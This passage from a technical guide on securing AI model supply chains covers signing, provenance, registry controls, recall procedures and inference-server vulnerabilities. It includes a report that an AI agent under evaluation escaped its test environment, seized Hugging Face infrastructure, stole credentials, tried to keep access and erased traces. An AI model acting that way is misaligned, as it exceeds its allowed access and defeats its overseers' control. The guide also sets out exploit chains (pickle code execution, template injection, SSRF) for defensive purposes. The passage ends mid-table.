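If someone changes one byte of the chat template before the insurer downloads it, the template's hash becomes 2fa6…, so step 5 fails. The signature is still valid and the other two files still match, so the insurer knows which file to investigate.

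| What the attacker does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Writes 2fa6… into the manifest | The signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is valid but isn't ExampleLab's |
| Adds a Python file and leaves the other three alone | Only a rule against files missing from the manifest |
| Deletes the signature | Only a rule against unsigned models |
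| Substitutes an older model that ExampleLab signed | Only a check of the model's name and version |

The signed manifest also has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. Publishers often sign only the weights, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), so an attacker can alter the templates and configuration without invalidating the signature.

### The OpenSSF format and its cost

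The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for such signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single file, separate from the model, that holds the manifest and its signature. Because this file is separate, it works with any model format, and the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free signing service described below.

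One objection to signing models is that they are too large to hash quickly. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, tested this on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Their software splits a large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, hashes them in parallel, and then hashes the list of results:

*H*(*H*(*C*₁) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ))

Hashing and signing the 30 GB Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds. The 2.3 TB Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent hashing, because files larger than the machine's memory had to be read from disk.

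A server can avoid most of that delay by hashing the model as it downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this added less than 0.1% to the time of a 37-minute, 140 GB download. Hashing the files afterwards added 53%, because the server had to read them all from disk again. The added time is therefore a poor reason for the insurer to skip checking an 8-billion-parameter model.

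### How Sigstore ties a signature to an identity

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign as that publisher until someone notices. Sigstore reduces this risk by using each key only briefly.

1. The publisher's software creates a new key pair.
2. The publisher logs in through an *identity provider*, such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms an email address or the identity of an automated build system.
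3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate linking the public key to that identity. It typically lasts ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature, the certificate and the manifest's hash to Rekor, a public log that allows additions but not deletions.
5. Rekor returns proof that it has added the entry. The software puts this proof in the signature file and no longer needs the private key.

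The insurer may check the signature months after the certificate has expired. It therefore needs evidence, from either the log or a separate timestamping service, that the signature was made within the ten minutes the certificate was valid.

But a valid signature offers little protection until the insurer checks whose it is. Anyone with an email account can get a certificate, so the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it. The model-signing tool's verification command therefore takes the signer's expected identity and identity provider. The insurer should get both from ExampleLab's own website, for the same reason it copies the model's name from there.

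In December 2026 *No, not RSA-2048*, from the software security company Chainguard, described a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key under which a single 64-byte signature was valid for every possible message. Because a timestamp covers the signature, an attacker could presumably reuse a timestamp from the original ten minutes with any new file. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions that day. The model-signing tool is built on the Python version, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, so the insurer should update its copy before relying on it.

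### Stolen accounts and dishonest publishers

In the earlier example, an attacker used an ExampleLab employee's hub password on 10 June to add altered weights. If ExampleLab signs its releases through a separate build system, the attacker can still upload a model but can't give it the expected signature. The model then fails the insurer's signature check, even if the insurer has forgotten to pin a version.

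Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities itself and sign every upload by default. This would probably get far more models signed, but the signatures would not protect against a stolen hub password, because the thief could sign as well. Large developers should probably keep their signing identity separate from their hub account. For a hobbyist who would otherwise not sign, the hub's signature would still protect against tampering on mirrors.

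ExampleLab can monitor the public log for entries under its own identity, spot any signature it didn't make, and warn its users. This reveals misuse only after it has happened, and only if someone is checking. The log also records who signed a model but not which site distributed it, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes, so an investigator can't use it to trace a bad copy to a particular mirror.

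A signature doesn't show that a model is safe. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, argues that signatures still create accountability, because users can stop trusting a publisher who signs something false. This works for a company with a reputation to lose, but it would do little against someone like the Qwen2 attacker, who could open another account.

### Recording how a model was made

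A signed manifest identifies the files but doesn't record where they came from. A *provenance statement* is a signed record of how an artifact was produced. The best-known format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software builds. The format includes fields for the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment and the hashes of the inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

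If the insurer trained chat-8b further on its own claim letters, the statement might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | One hash covering the manifest of the new model |
| Builder | The insurer's training system |
| Instructions | The training script, at one exact commit |
| Parameters | Learning rate, number of passes through the data |
| Environment | Versions of PyTorch and other software |
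| Inputs | The hash of the original chat-8b and of the training letters |

A derived model should refer to its parent by hash, as in the last row, because a name can later refer to a different model. If investigators later found a backdoor in one version of chat-8b, they could use these records to trace its fine-tuned copies. Every further change needs a new manifest and signature, and each statement can point to the previous one.

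A signed statement of origin is only a claim by whoever signed it. When attackers compromised the Ultralytics YOLO library in December 2024, the project's own release process produced the first malicious releases and gave them valid statements, so checking the statements would not have stopped them. The attackers uploaded later releases with a stolen token, and these had no statements. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that this difference let investigators separate the two batches.

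Training data is harder to verify, because few companies want to publish it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish a short cryptographic commitment to their data. A developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the committed set without revealing the rest. For small models, developers can also prove that the whole training process ran as described, but no one has shown a method that does this for large models with a reasonable amount of computation.

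### Bills of materials for AI

A *bill of materials* lists a product's components, so that when someone discovers a fault in one, a company can find every system that contains it. Provenance instead records how a single artifact was made. The two main formats for software bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. Both predate the current demand for AI records, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that they did not capture the full complexity of AI systems.

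On 12 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries and the European Commission published G7 guidance on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials. According to CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, it covers models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies. Following it, the insurer would list the chat model, the embedding model, the software that runs them and any disclosed training data.

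The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). On 29 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also replaced the 2021 baseline for ordinary software with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says applies to AI software too.

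A complete bill of materials can still be wrong. The generator used for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) fills in the fields from a repository's public metadata, configuration and model card, which is the description written by the publisher. Such a tool might well have produced a credible-looking record for the fake Privacy Filter, whose description was copied. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the G7 document calls a bill of materials "not sufficient" on its own and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

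### Why a converted model loses its signature

Quantising a model changes its hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover a quantised GGUF copy made by someone else. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that proves only who made it, since they could also sign a copy they had tampered with.

The obvious way to verify a converted model file is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion with certainty. The original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148 of them (75%), but all 198 lacked a record of the software environment, for which GGUF has no standard field.

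The environment matters because processors and compilers differ in when they round. Suppose a program calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 and keeps three significant digits. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If the processor or compiler combines the two operations, the program rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088. During quantisation, such a difference can change the step size the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

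Despite the result of zero out of 198, some of these files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. With only the details on the model pages, they reproduced one. After they added the compiler's rounding setting and the exact format of each group of weights, they reproduced seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an Arm processor. Turning off combined operations removed the differences between the two processors for most formats, and had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested.

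A calibration file records how much each of a model's weights matters. Regenerating one model's file from the same text reproduced none of its 186 entries exactly, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and include its hash in the signed record.

Accepting a near match would be risky, because ordinary differences between environments could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit escaped the statistical test. Even an exact match doesn't rule out the quantisation backdoors described earlier, because an honest conversion reproduces them.

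If the insurer quantises chat-8b itself, it should first verify the signature on ExampleLab's original, then sign the quantised model. Its record should include the original's hash, the conversion software's version, the compiler settings, the format of each group of weights and the hash of any calibration file.

### Who signs and who checks

Google (2023) was already urging developers to use SLSA and Sigstore for models in October 2023. Three years later, adoption is uneven.

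| Hub or tool | What it offers | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | OpenSSF signatures | Every NVIDIA model published there since March 2025, according to CoSAI |
| Kaggle | OpenSSF signatures | "Actively adopting" the format, according to HiddenLayer |
| Hugging Face | Optional signatures on commits, using keys that publishers manage | Under 2% of models, in studies from 2023 and 2024 |
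| KServe, which runs models on Kubernetes | Signature checks during download | Proposed and under review in July 2026 |
| Red Hat Trusted Artifact Signer | Checks models already on disk before a server starts | Available, but operators must choose which servers it covers |

The Hugging Face figure is old, and it doesn't count OpenSSF signatures, which came later. Signing is more common in ordinary software, though the comparison is rough. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion commits to software projects, but only 0.02% of the signed commits used Sigstore or similar certificates.

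Defaults probably explain much of the difference between NVIDIA's catalogue and Hugging Face. NVIDIA signs models as part of publishing, while Hugging Face's publishers have to set up and manage their own keys. npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, has taken NVIDIA's approach since July 2025. Nesbitt reports that it automatically creates provenance statements for developers who publish through its recommended login system.

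A signature is useless unless someone checks it. The Python package site PyPI stopped accepting an older type of signature in 2023, after few developers had used it and many of the signatures had proved impossible to verify. For models, checking during download is still manual, according to Kliukovkin, who wrote the KServe proposal. Under that proposal, an operator could choose between a warning and a strict mode that refuses to start the server if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking software crashes. A warning alone provides no protection, because the server still loads the model. The strict mode lets an attacker who controls the storage cause an outage by deleting a signature, but Kliukovkin considers the mode worth that risk.

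The insurer can't make ExampleLab sign its models. If ExampleLab doesn't sign them, the insurer can put the hashes it recorded at approval into a manifest and sign the manifest with its own key. Its servers could then detect any later change to the files, but the signature wouldn't be evidence that the files came from ExampleLab.

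## Running an internal registry and containing a breach

Once the insurer has signed a model with its own key, its servers will load that model without further checks. The insurer therefore needs a fixed procedure for deciding what to sign, a registry that enforces it, and a way to withdraw a model found to be bad after approval.

### Admitting a model

A new model goes through seven steps in this order.

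| Step | What happens | Who approves | Which machine does the work | What that machine must not hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | The insurer downloads one pinned commit into storage that its servers can't read | A platform engineer | A download machine that can reach the hub | The signing key, or any right to write to the registry |
| 2. Identify | An engineer confirms the publisher's account, checks any signature and records the commit and hashes | A second platform engineer | A machine that hashes the files without loading them | Hub tokens, the signing key |
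| 3. Convert | A program saves pickle weights as safetensors and makes any quantised copy | A platform engineer | A disposable container with no network | Any credential |
| 4. Scan | Scanners check the original and converted files, and an engineer reads the chat template | A security engineer | A second disposable container with no network | Any credential |
| 5. Test | The model answers test questions with the settings planned for live use | The manager of the claims application | A test server with invented claim files | Passwords for live systems |
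| 6. Sign | The signing service signs the manifest of the tested files | The head of security | A service that receives the manifest but never the model | Hub tokens, or the right to promote |
| 7. Promote | The registry makes the version available to the servers | A release manager who uploaded none of the files | The registry | Hub tokens, the signing key |

The developer's signature covers only the original files, so the insurer has to check it before conversion changes their hashes. The insurer tests the model after conversion because quantisation can activate hidden behaviour, then signs the files that passed. If anyone edits a file later, even to fix a typo in the chat template, the new version goes back to the scan step.

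The insurer converts files before scanning them because the servers will load the converted files, which don't exist until the conversion finishes. The container therefore opens a pickle file that no scanner has examined, but scanners miss some malicious files, so the insurer would have to be able to tolerate a compromise of that container even if it scanned first. A team that wants to reject obvious malware early can also run a quick scan in quarantine, as long as nobody relaxes the container's isolation after a clean result.

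A container with no network can't fetch its own input, so a separate scheduling program provides it as a read-only folder, waits for the container to finish, copies one output folder and deletes the container. The insurer should still be suspicious of the output. Any malicious code in the pickle file would have run in the same container that wrote the safetensors file, and could have changed the weights in ways the later tests might not detect.

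A small company may not have enough people for all these roles. It can combine most of them, but nobody should promote a model that they uploaded.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face opens strangers' files on a far larger scale. Its *workers*, or background programs, process uploaded datasets. The July 2026 break-in started with one of these workers. The intruder was an AI system that OpenAI was evaluating.

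noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's technical report. The attack went through these stages.

1. The intruder supplied a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the worker itself. The worker compared web addresses with a list of permitted sites but did not check local paths, so it returned the files' contents. These included its own source code and its environment variables, which held passwords and tokens. No hostile code had run yet.
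2. A second configuration contained a malicious template. The worker processed it with Jinja2, the language used for chat templates, and ran the intruder's code.
3. From the worker's container, the intruder obtained the credentials of the *node*, the machine underneath, and then took full control of that machine.
4. It read the secrets stored in the cluster, a group of nodes that Kubernetes manages together. One was a key for signing identity tokens, so the intruder could now issue valid tokens to itself.
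5. At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, a single stolen credential gave it administrator rights in several internal clusters. The credential belonged to a shared connector that someone had put in the most privileged group by mistake.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from the test environment and setting up a control channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over nodes and clusters |
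| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and removing traces |

The first action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the network connection. The total of roughly 17,600 actions measures activity rather than damage, since it includes the escape from OpenAI's systems and many repeated actions. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analyses files the intruder left in two public repositories. It describes one attack that the intruder launched at six copies of the same component within six minutes, with identical results.

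Several monitoring systems raised alerts during those days, but Hugging Face did not rank them highly enough or connect them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed both routes into the worker, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, including at weekends. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

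The intruder reached only a small amount of customer material. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which lists five datasets, apparently connected to the tests the AI system was taking, and operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found that the intruder had altered no public models. The intruder gained write access to the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised commits, and the published software packages and container images matched their expected hashes.

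These findings come from the victim, and noze notes that no outside investigator had confirmed them. HiddenLayer's independent evidence covers less than nine hours of the campaign and includes a change to a container image whose purpose HiddenLayer couldn't determine. The image may have been an internal one that Hugging Face never published, in which case the two accounts agree, but the change is still a good reason to want an outside report. The insurer can check its own chat model without such a report, using the hashes it recorded in March.

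Like Hugging Face's worker, the insurer's conversion and scanning containers open files that strangers wrote. So do less obvious programs, such as one that previews a dataset or reads model descriptions for a registry's search page. An attacker can reach any of them by getting a file into the queue, without connecting to them directly. The insurer should therefore treat each one as a service exposed to the internet, even if it is deep inside the company's network. The security software company Elastic recommends listing every process that reads untrusted datasets or models, and treating it as urgent if one starts something unexpected, such as a command shell or a download tool.

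If the insurer had opened the July dataset in its conversion container, the first attack would have found no passwords in the environment. The second would have run code but had no network to send anything over. An attacker could still try to break out of the container into the host machine, so the host should hold no valuable credentials either. The host should also be unable to reach the cloud provider's *metadata service*, which supplies a machine's credentials to programs running on it. Hugging Face blocked its containers' access to that service only after the breach.

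### Flaws in registry software

The registry is a program too, and an attacker who controls it can bypass all seven steps. JFrog's Artifactory stores a company's approved packages and models. It can also act as a proxy, downloading files from Hugging Face and other public sites and keeping copies. The July intruder began in a test environment whose only outside connection was an Artifactory proxy, and HiddenLayer reports that it escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

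JFrog released Artifactory 7.161.15 on 27 July. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight of the flaws. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* warns that an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. Anonymous access is off by default, so many companies were probably safe from the worst case.

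A month later, JFrog fixed CVE-2026-82329, which required no such condition. Under the default settings, anyone who could reach the server over the network might gain administrator rights without logging in. A company that had upgraded to 7.161.15 in July but installed no later update was still vulnerable.

MLflow, an open-source program that records training experiments and stores model versions, also had serious flaws. The table combines JFrog's advisories with the MLflow entries from MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), Action1's *CVE-2026-64849*, Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-2033 Detail* (2026). Each Artifactory version in the table is for one release branch, and JFrog lists others.

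| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can gain | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-82329 | Network access and default settings | Administrator rights | 7.161.20 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-69105 | Network access, no login | Untrusted files in the cache | 7.161.16 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-69106 | An account with few rights | Altered cache records that lead to untrusted files | 7.146.28 |
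| Artifactory, CVE-2026-68754 | The right to publish | Changes to protected content, without the right to delete it | 7.161.16 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-68755 | The right to write release bundles, and specific conditions | Misleading records of what was promoted | 7.161.16 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | Network access, no login | Replies from internal systems, including the cloud metadata service | 3.15.0 |
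| MLflow, CVE-2026-69148 | Any account | Other users' model files | 3.15.0 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2635 | Network access and an unchanged default password | Administrator rights and code execution | 3.16.1 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2033 | Network access, no login | Code execution with the service's permissions | NVD names no version |

Criminals have used at least one of these. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 20 August that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-64849 to steal credentials. MLflow lets users enter a web address for automatic notifications. It checked that address before sending a test message, but it followed any redirect without checking the new destination. An attacker could therefore supply an address that passed the check and then redirected MLflow to the metadata service.

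Upgrading to 3.15.0 closed that route but left the default password in place for anyone who had never changed it. The Zero Day Initiative had reported the password problem to MLflow's developers in October 2025.

The insurer should keep its registry off the internet and let only the admission machines and model servers connect to it. It should also run the hub proxy on a separate server, because the proxy must connect to outside sites and the registry doesn't. Someone has to be responsible for updating both. JFrog issued another Artifactory release on 26 October to fix several high-severity flaws, and is withholding the details while customers upgrade.

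### Controlling who can change a model

*HTB* (0xdf, 2026) works through a training exercise that shows the risk of letting one account do everything. A fictional recruitment site scores CVs with a model stored in MLflow. The player logs in with an example password from MLflow's documentation and overwrites the stored model. The next time the site scores a CV, it loads the replacement and runs the player's code, without anyone at the site having to approve the change or restart a server.

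A stronger password would have helped, but passwords and tokens leak. The insurer can limit what an attacker can do with a stolen one by giving each automated job its own *publishing token*, which allows uploads only to one model's quarantine area and expires within about an hour. If several jobs share a token, investigators can't tell from the log which job uploaded a file. Artifactory 7.173.8, released in October 2026, made it easier for administrators to give automated jobs short-lived access to one resource, without writing a separate rule for each repository.

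The account that uploads a model should not be able to promote it, and the release manager's account should not be able to upload, so that an attacker has to steal both. A flaw in the registry can still let an attacker bypass these permissions, as in CVE-2026-68754 and CVE-2026-68755. So the servers should check the insurer's signature and the file hashes before loading a model, instead of relying on the registry's "approved" label.

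Versions should also be *immutable*, meaning that once version 2.0 refers to a manifest, nobody can make it refer to another. A correction becomes version 2.1. A label such as "production" can still move between versions, but the registry should log each move. In the training exercise, immutable versions would have forced the player to create a new version, and a site set to load a fixed version would not have loaded the new one. An administrator may still be able to switch immutability off, so the insurer should log changes to that setting too.

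The log should record the account, machine, time and file hash for every upload, promotion and download. The registry should immediately send each entry to a separate system that the registry's administrators can't edit. This protects the evidence if an attacker takes over the registry. Another Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66375, let a user with few rights permanently remove protected internal records.

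### A worked recall

Suppose that on 2 December a security company publishes the hash (d40b…) of a malicious pickle file. When a program loads the file, hidden code copies the machine's environment variables to an outside server. The insurer finds the hash in its registry, where it matches version 2.0 of the car-damage model. The insurer had to keep this version in pickle format and promoted it on 14 September.

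**Finding derived versions.** The registry records the hash of each version's parent. A search for versions with the parent d40b… finds version 2.1 (77e1…), which the insurer fine-tuned on its own photographs on 5 October. A search for the parent 77e1… finds version 2.2 (c3f2…), a quantised copy. No version has c3f2… as its parent. Searching only for versions derived directly from d40b… would have missed version 2.2, which is now in use.

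The later versions may not contain the malicious code, because the training program wrote them as new files. But that program loaded version 2.0 first, so the code ran on the training machine and could have altered anything the machine produced. The insurer recalls all three versions.

**Finding caches and running services.** Deployment records show three containers running version 2.2, and the registry's download log shows that the training machine also downloaded it. The log doesn't include a data scientist's laptop, because the data scientist tried the model on 7 September, before the insurer admitted it to the registry, and downloaded it straight from the hub. A search of company computers finds this copy in the laptop's Hugging Face cache, which keeps download records and timestamps, as Tech Jack Solutions (2026) points out in an advisory on another malicious repository. The search should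 recompute each file's hash rather than rely on its name.

**Withdrawing the files.** The insurer blocks all three hashes in the registry, the proxy and the servers' loading checks. This stops new copies from starting but doesn't affect models already in memory, so an engineer also disconnects the running containers, saves their logs and shuts them down. The team does this as it finds each machine, without waiting for a complete list. It keeps one copy of each file in quarantine as evidence. Until a replacement is ready, adjusters assess the photographs themselves.

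**Rotating credentials.** Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and canceling the old one. The insurer lists every credential that each machine could read after loading the bad file.

| Machine | First loaded version 2.0 | Credentials it could read |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist's laptop | 7 September | Hub token, cloud login, saved browser sessions |
| Test server | 11 September | Passwords for the test system |
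| Serving containers | 14 September | None |
| Training machine | 5 October | Access to the photograph store, a registry publishing token |

The insurer should rotate everything in the last column, even if its logs show no theft. In the Hugging Face breach, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, because the intruder had disguised the rest, which investigators found after working out the encoding. Expiry dates matter too. Among the files left in public, HiddenLayer found a cloud credential that expired about six hours after it was issued and a database credential that would work until someone replaced it.

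New credentials should go only to clean machines, or the same code may steal them again. The insurer should also try each old credential to confirm it no longer works. Before version 7.161.16, Artifactory could still accept a deleted user's credentials for a short time (CVE-2026-66376).

A thief could also have used the training machine's publishing token to upload files from 5 October onwards, because someone had set it to last until the end of the year when it should have expired within an hour. The publishing log shows one other upload with that token, a model that sorts repair invoices. Its parent is harmless and its hash isn't on anyone's list, but the insurer has to withdraw it too until someone establishes who uploaded it.

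**Restoring a known version.** The insurer rebuilds the laptop, the test server and the training machine from clean system images rather than trying to remove the malicious code. It then chooses version 1.4 of the car-damage model, which may be less accurate than version 2.2 but has a known origin. Version 1.4 came from a different original, and the insurer promoted it in June, before the first bad load on 7 September. The servers check its signature and hashes, and the claims team repeats the usual tests before putting it back into use.

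Tech Jack Solutions recommends blocking the attacker's known addresses for at least 30 days and logging every attempt to reach them. An attempt after the clean-up would suggest that the insurer missed a machine or that the attacker used a stolen credential to get into another.

The insurer can do all this quickly only if it already has the right records.

| Question during the recall | Record that must already exist |
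|---|---|
| Which versions came from the bad file? | The parent hash of every version |
| Who has a copy? | Download logs from the registry and proxy, and a way to search company computers by hash |
| What is running now? | The manifest hash that each server loaded, with start and stop times |
| What could the code have stolen? | A dated list of the credentials available to each machine |
| What else might the thief have uploaded? | A publishing log with a separate token for each job |
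| Which version is safe to restore? | Promotion records, signatures and the old files themselves |
| Which claims need another look? | The model version behind each assessment |

The last record is easy to forget because it belongs to the claims application rather than the registry. The security company described only credential theft, but code that can steal passwords could also change repair estimates. Without that record, the insurer would have to review every photograph the model had assessed since 14 September, including any assessed by an older, safe version.

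## The inference server as a trust boundary

A registry controls which model an inference server loads, but the running server also accepts prompts, links, commands and messages from other machines. An attacker who can exploit any of these inputs doesn't need to compromise the registry. The server is a valuable target because it handles every user's prompts and often holds cloud credentials.

| What enters | What operators often assume | Why the assumption can fail |
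|---|---|---|
| User requests | They contain only text, from people with an API key | Some contain Python objects or lists of numbers, and some addresses on the server don't check the key |
| Links to images and videos | The link leads to an image or video | The server may fetch any address, including internal ones, and the software that decodes media has bugs |
| Model files | An approved file is only data | Configuration, templates and pickle weights can all run code |
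| Management commands | Only administrators send them | They often use the same port as user requests, sometimes without a login |
| Messages between the server's own programs | Only those programs can send them | The port may accept connections from any machine on the network |

### Requests that contain more than text

vLLM also accepts *prompt embeddings*, the numbers a model would otherwise compute from a user's text. From version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1, the code that loaded them had a flaw, CVE-2025-62164. vLLM did use PyTorch's weights_only mode, which blocks unapproved functions, but here the numbers themselves were the danger.

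A *sparse* tensor saves space by listing only its nonzero values and their positions. vLLM expands it into a full grid before use. PyTorch can check that every position falls inside the grid, but version 2.8 turned this check off by default, according to GCVE's *GHSA-MRW7-HF4F-83PF* (2025). Without the check, if a tensor describes a grid of 1,000 cells but gives one value the position 50,000, PyTorch writes that value into memory outside the grid. This can crash the server and might let an attacker run code.

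Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the flaw as exploitable without logging in, but its severity score is based on an attacker with an ordinary account. Both descriptions can be right, because vLLM requires no key unless the operator sets one. Red Hat offers no workaround, so operators have to upgrade.

SGLang has an optional feature that lets users send code with their requests. The code defines a *logit processor*, a function that changes how likely a model is to choose each possible next token. If the operator turns on `--enable-custom-logit-processor`, the server rebuilds each submitted function with dill, an extended version of pickle, so anyone who can send a request can run any code on the server.

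Antiproof, which found this flaw (CVE-2026-7304), lists SGLang versions from 0.4.1.post7 onwards as affected. The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. On 18 May 2026, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported that no patch existed and that SGLang's maintainers had not responded.

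Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes an attack whose requests looked much more ordinary. The attack combined three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) and needed no login.

1. Triton's Python backend runs models in a separate process. The two exchange data through *shared memory*, an area that any program can open if it knows the name and has permission. When an attacker sent a certain oversized request, the error message included the name of this private area.
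2. Triton also lets clients register shared memory of their own, which saves sending large inputs over the network. It didn't check whose memory a client was registering, so the attacker could register the private area.
3. The attacker could then read and change the backend's private data with normal requests, and from there potentially take over the server.

Wiz did not publish the details of the final takeover. Other backends also rely on the Python backend, so a team that serves no Python models may still have been vulnerable. NVIDIA fixed the three flaws in version 25.07, 81 days after Wiz reported them. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), that version still had another flaw in the same shared memory that could crash the server, so operators need 25.08 or later.

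Some attacks aim only to stop the service. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that lets anyone exhaust a vLLM server's memory without logging in, through the server's support for Nemotron-VL.

### Links that the server follows

Models that accept images or video often receive them as links, which the server opens. CVE-2026-22778 could let an attacker take control of a vLLM server through a malicious video link. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the attack combined two faults.

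- **A leaked address.** Operating systems load programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes memory attacks harder. When a user sent an invalid image, vLLM's error message revealed one of these addresses.
- **A decoder bug.** Video frames store brightness and colour separately, and brightness usually takes more space. The decoder for one image format, JPEG2000, let the file decide which area of memory each should go into and didn't check that it would fit. A malicious file could therefore overwrite the memory next to a colour area.

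The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1, which removed memory addresses from error messages and updated the video library. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that an API key did not prevent the attack, because one of vLLM's endpoints could process the malicious request before authentication. Only servers with a video model were vulnerable, so the insurer's text-only chat model was not affected, but a model that reviews dashcam footage would have been.

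Up to version 0.12.2, LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched any web address that a user supplied as an image link, including addresses inside the operator's network. This flaw, called *server-side request forgery*, lets an attacker use the server to send requests to internal systems that the attacker can't reach directly. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that version 0.12.3 blocks internal addresses.

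### Management commands and replacement models

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, most of which an attacker can exploit without logging in. Four involve functions that only an administrator should use.

- One command loads an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. SGLang blocks dangerous pickle functions in the upload, but its list of them is incomplete, like the forbidden lists in file scanners.
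- Another replaces the running model's weights with files from a Hugging Face repository. It can fall back to loading pickle files without PyTorch's restrictions.
- A status page reveals API keys if the operator has set only an administrator key.
- If the operator has set no keys at all, an attacker can use two commands together to copy all the model's weights to another machine.

Even if the insurer puts a model through all seven admission steps and checks its signature at startup, the command that replaces weights could leave the server running different weights an hour later. Blocking that command prevents this, but a malicious model file can also compromise the server at startup, as with CVE-2026-5760 in SGLang and CVE-2026-41523 in vLLM.

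CERT/CC listed no patches for the six flaws and advised operators to turn off any commands they don't use. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes another SGLang flaw that lets remote attackers run Python code. It affects SGLang versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22.

### Messages between workers

Serving a large model can take several processes or machines, called *workers*, which exchange messages. Many projects send these messages with ZeroMQ, a networking library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, so anyone who can connect to the port of a worker that uses this function can run code on that worker.

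Oligo Security found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and later in several other inference servers. It named the pattern ShadowMQ because programmers had copied the faulty code from project to project. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News (2025) traces the problem to Meta's code, but the copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM, so Meta's and vLLM's programmers may have made the same mistake independently.

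| Project | Response, according to Oligo |
|---|---|
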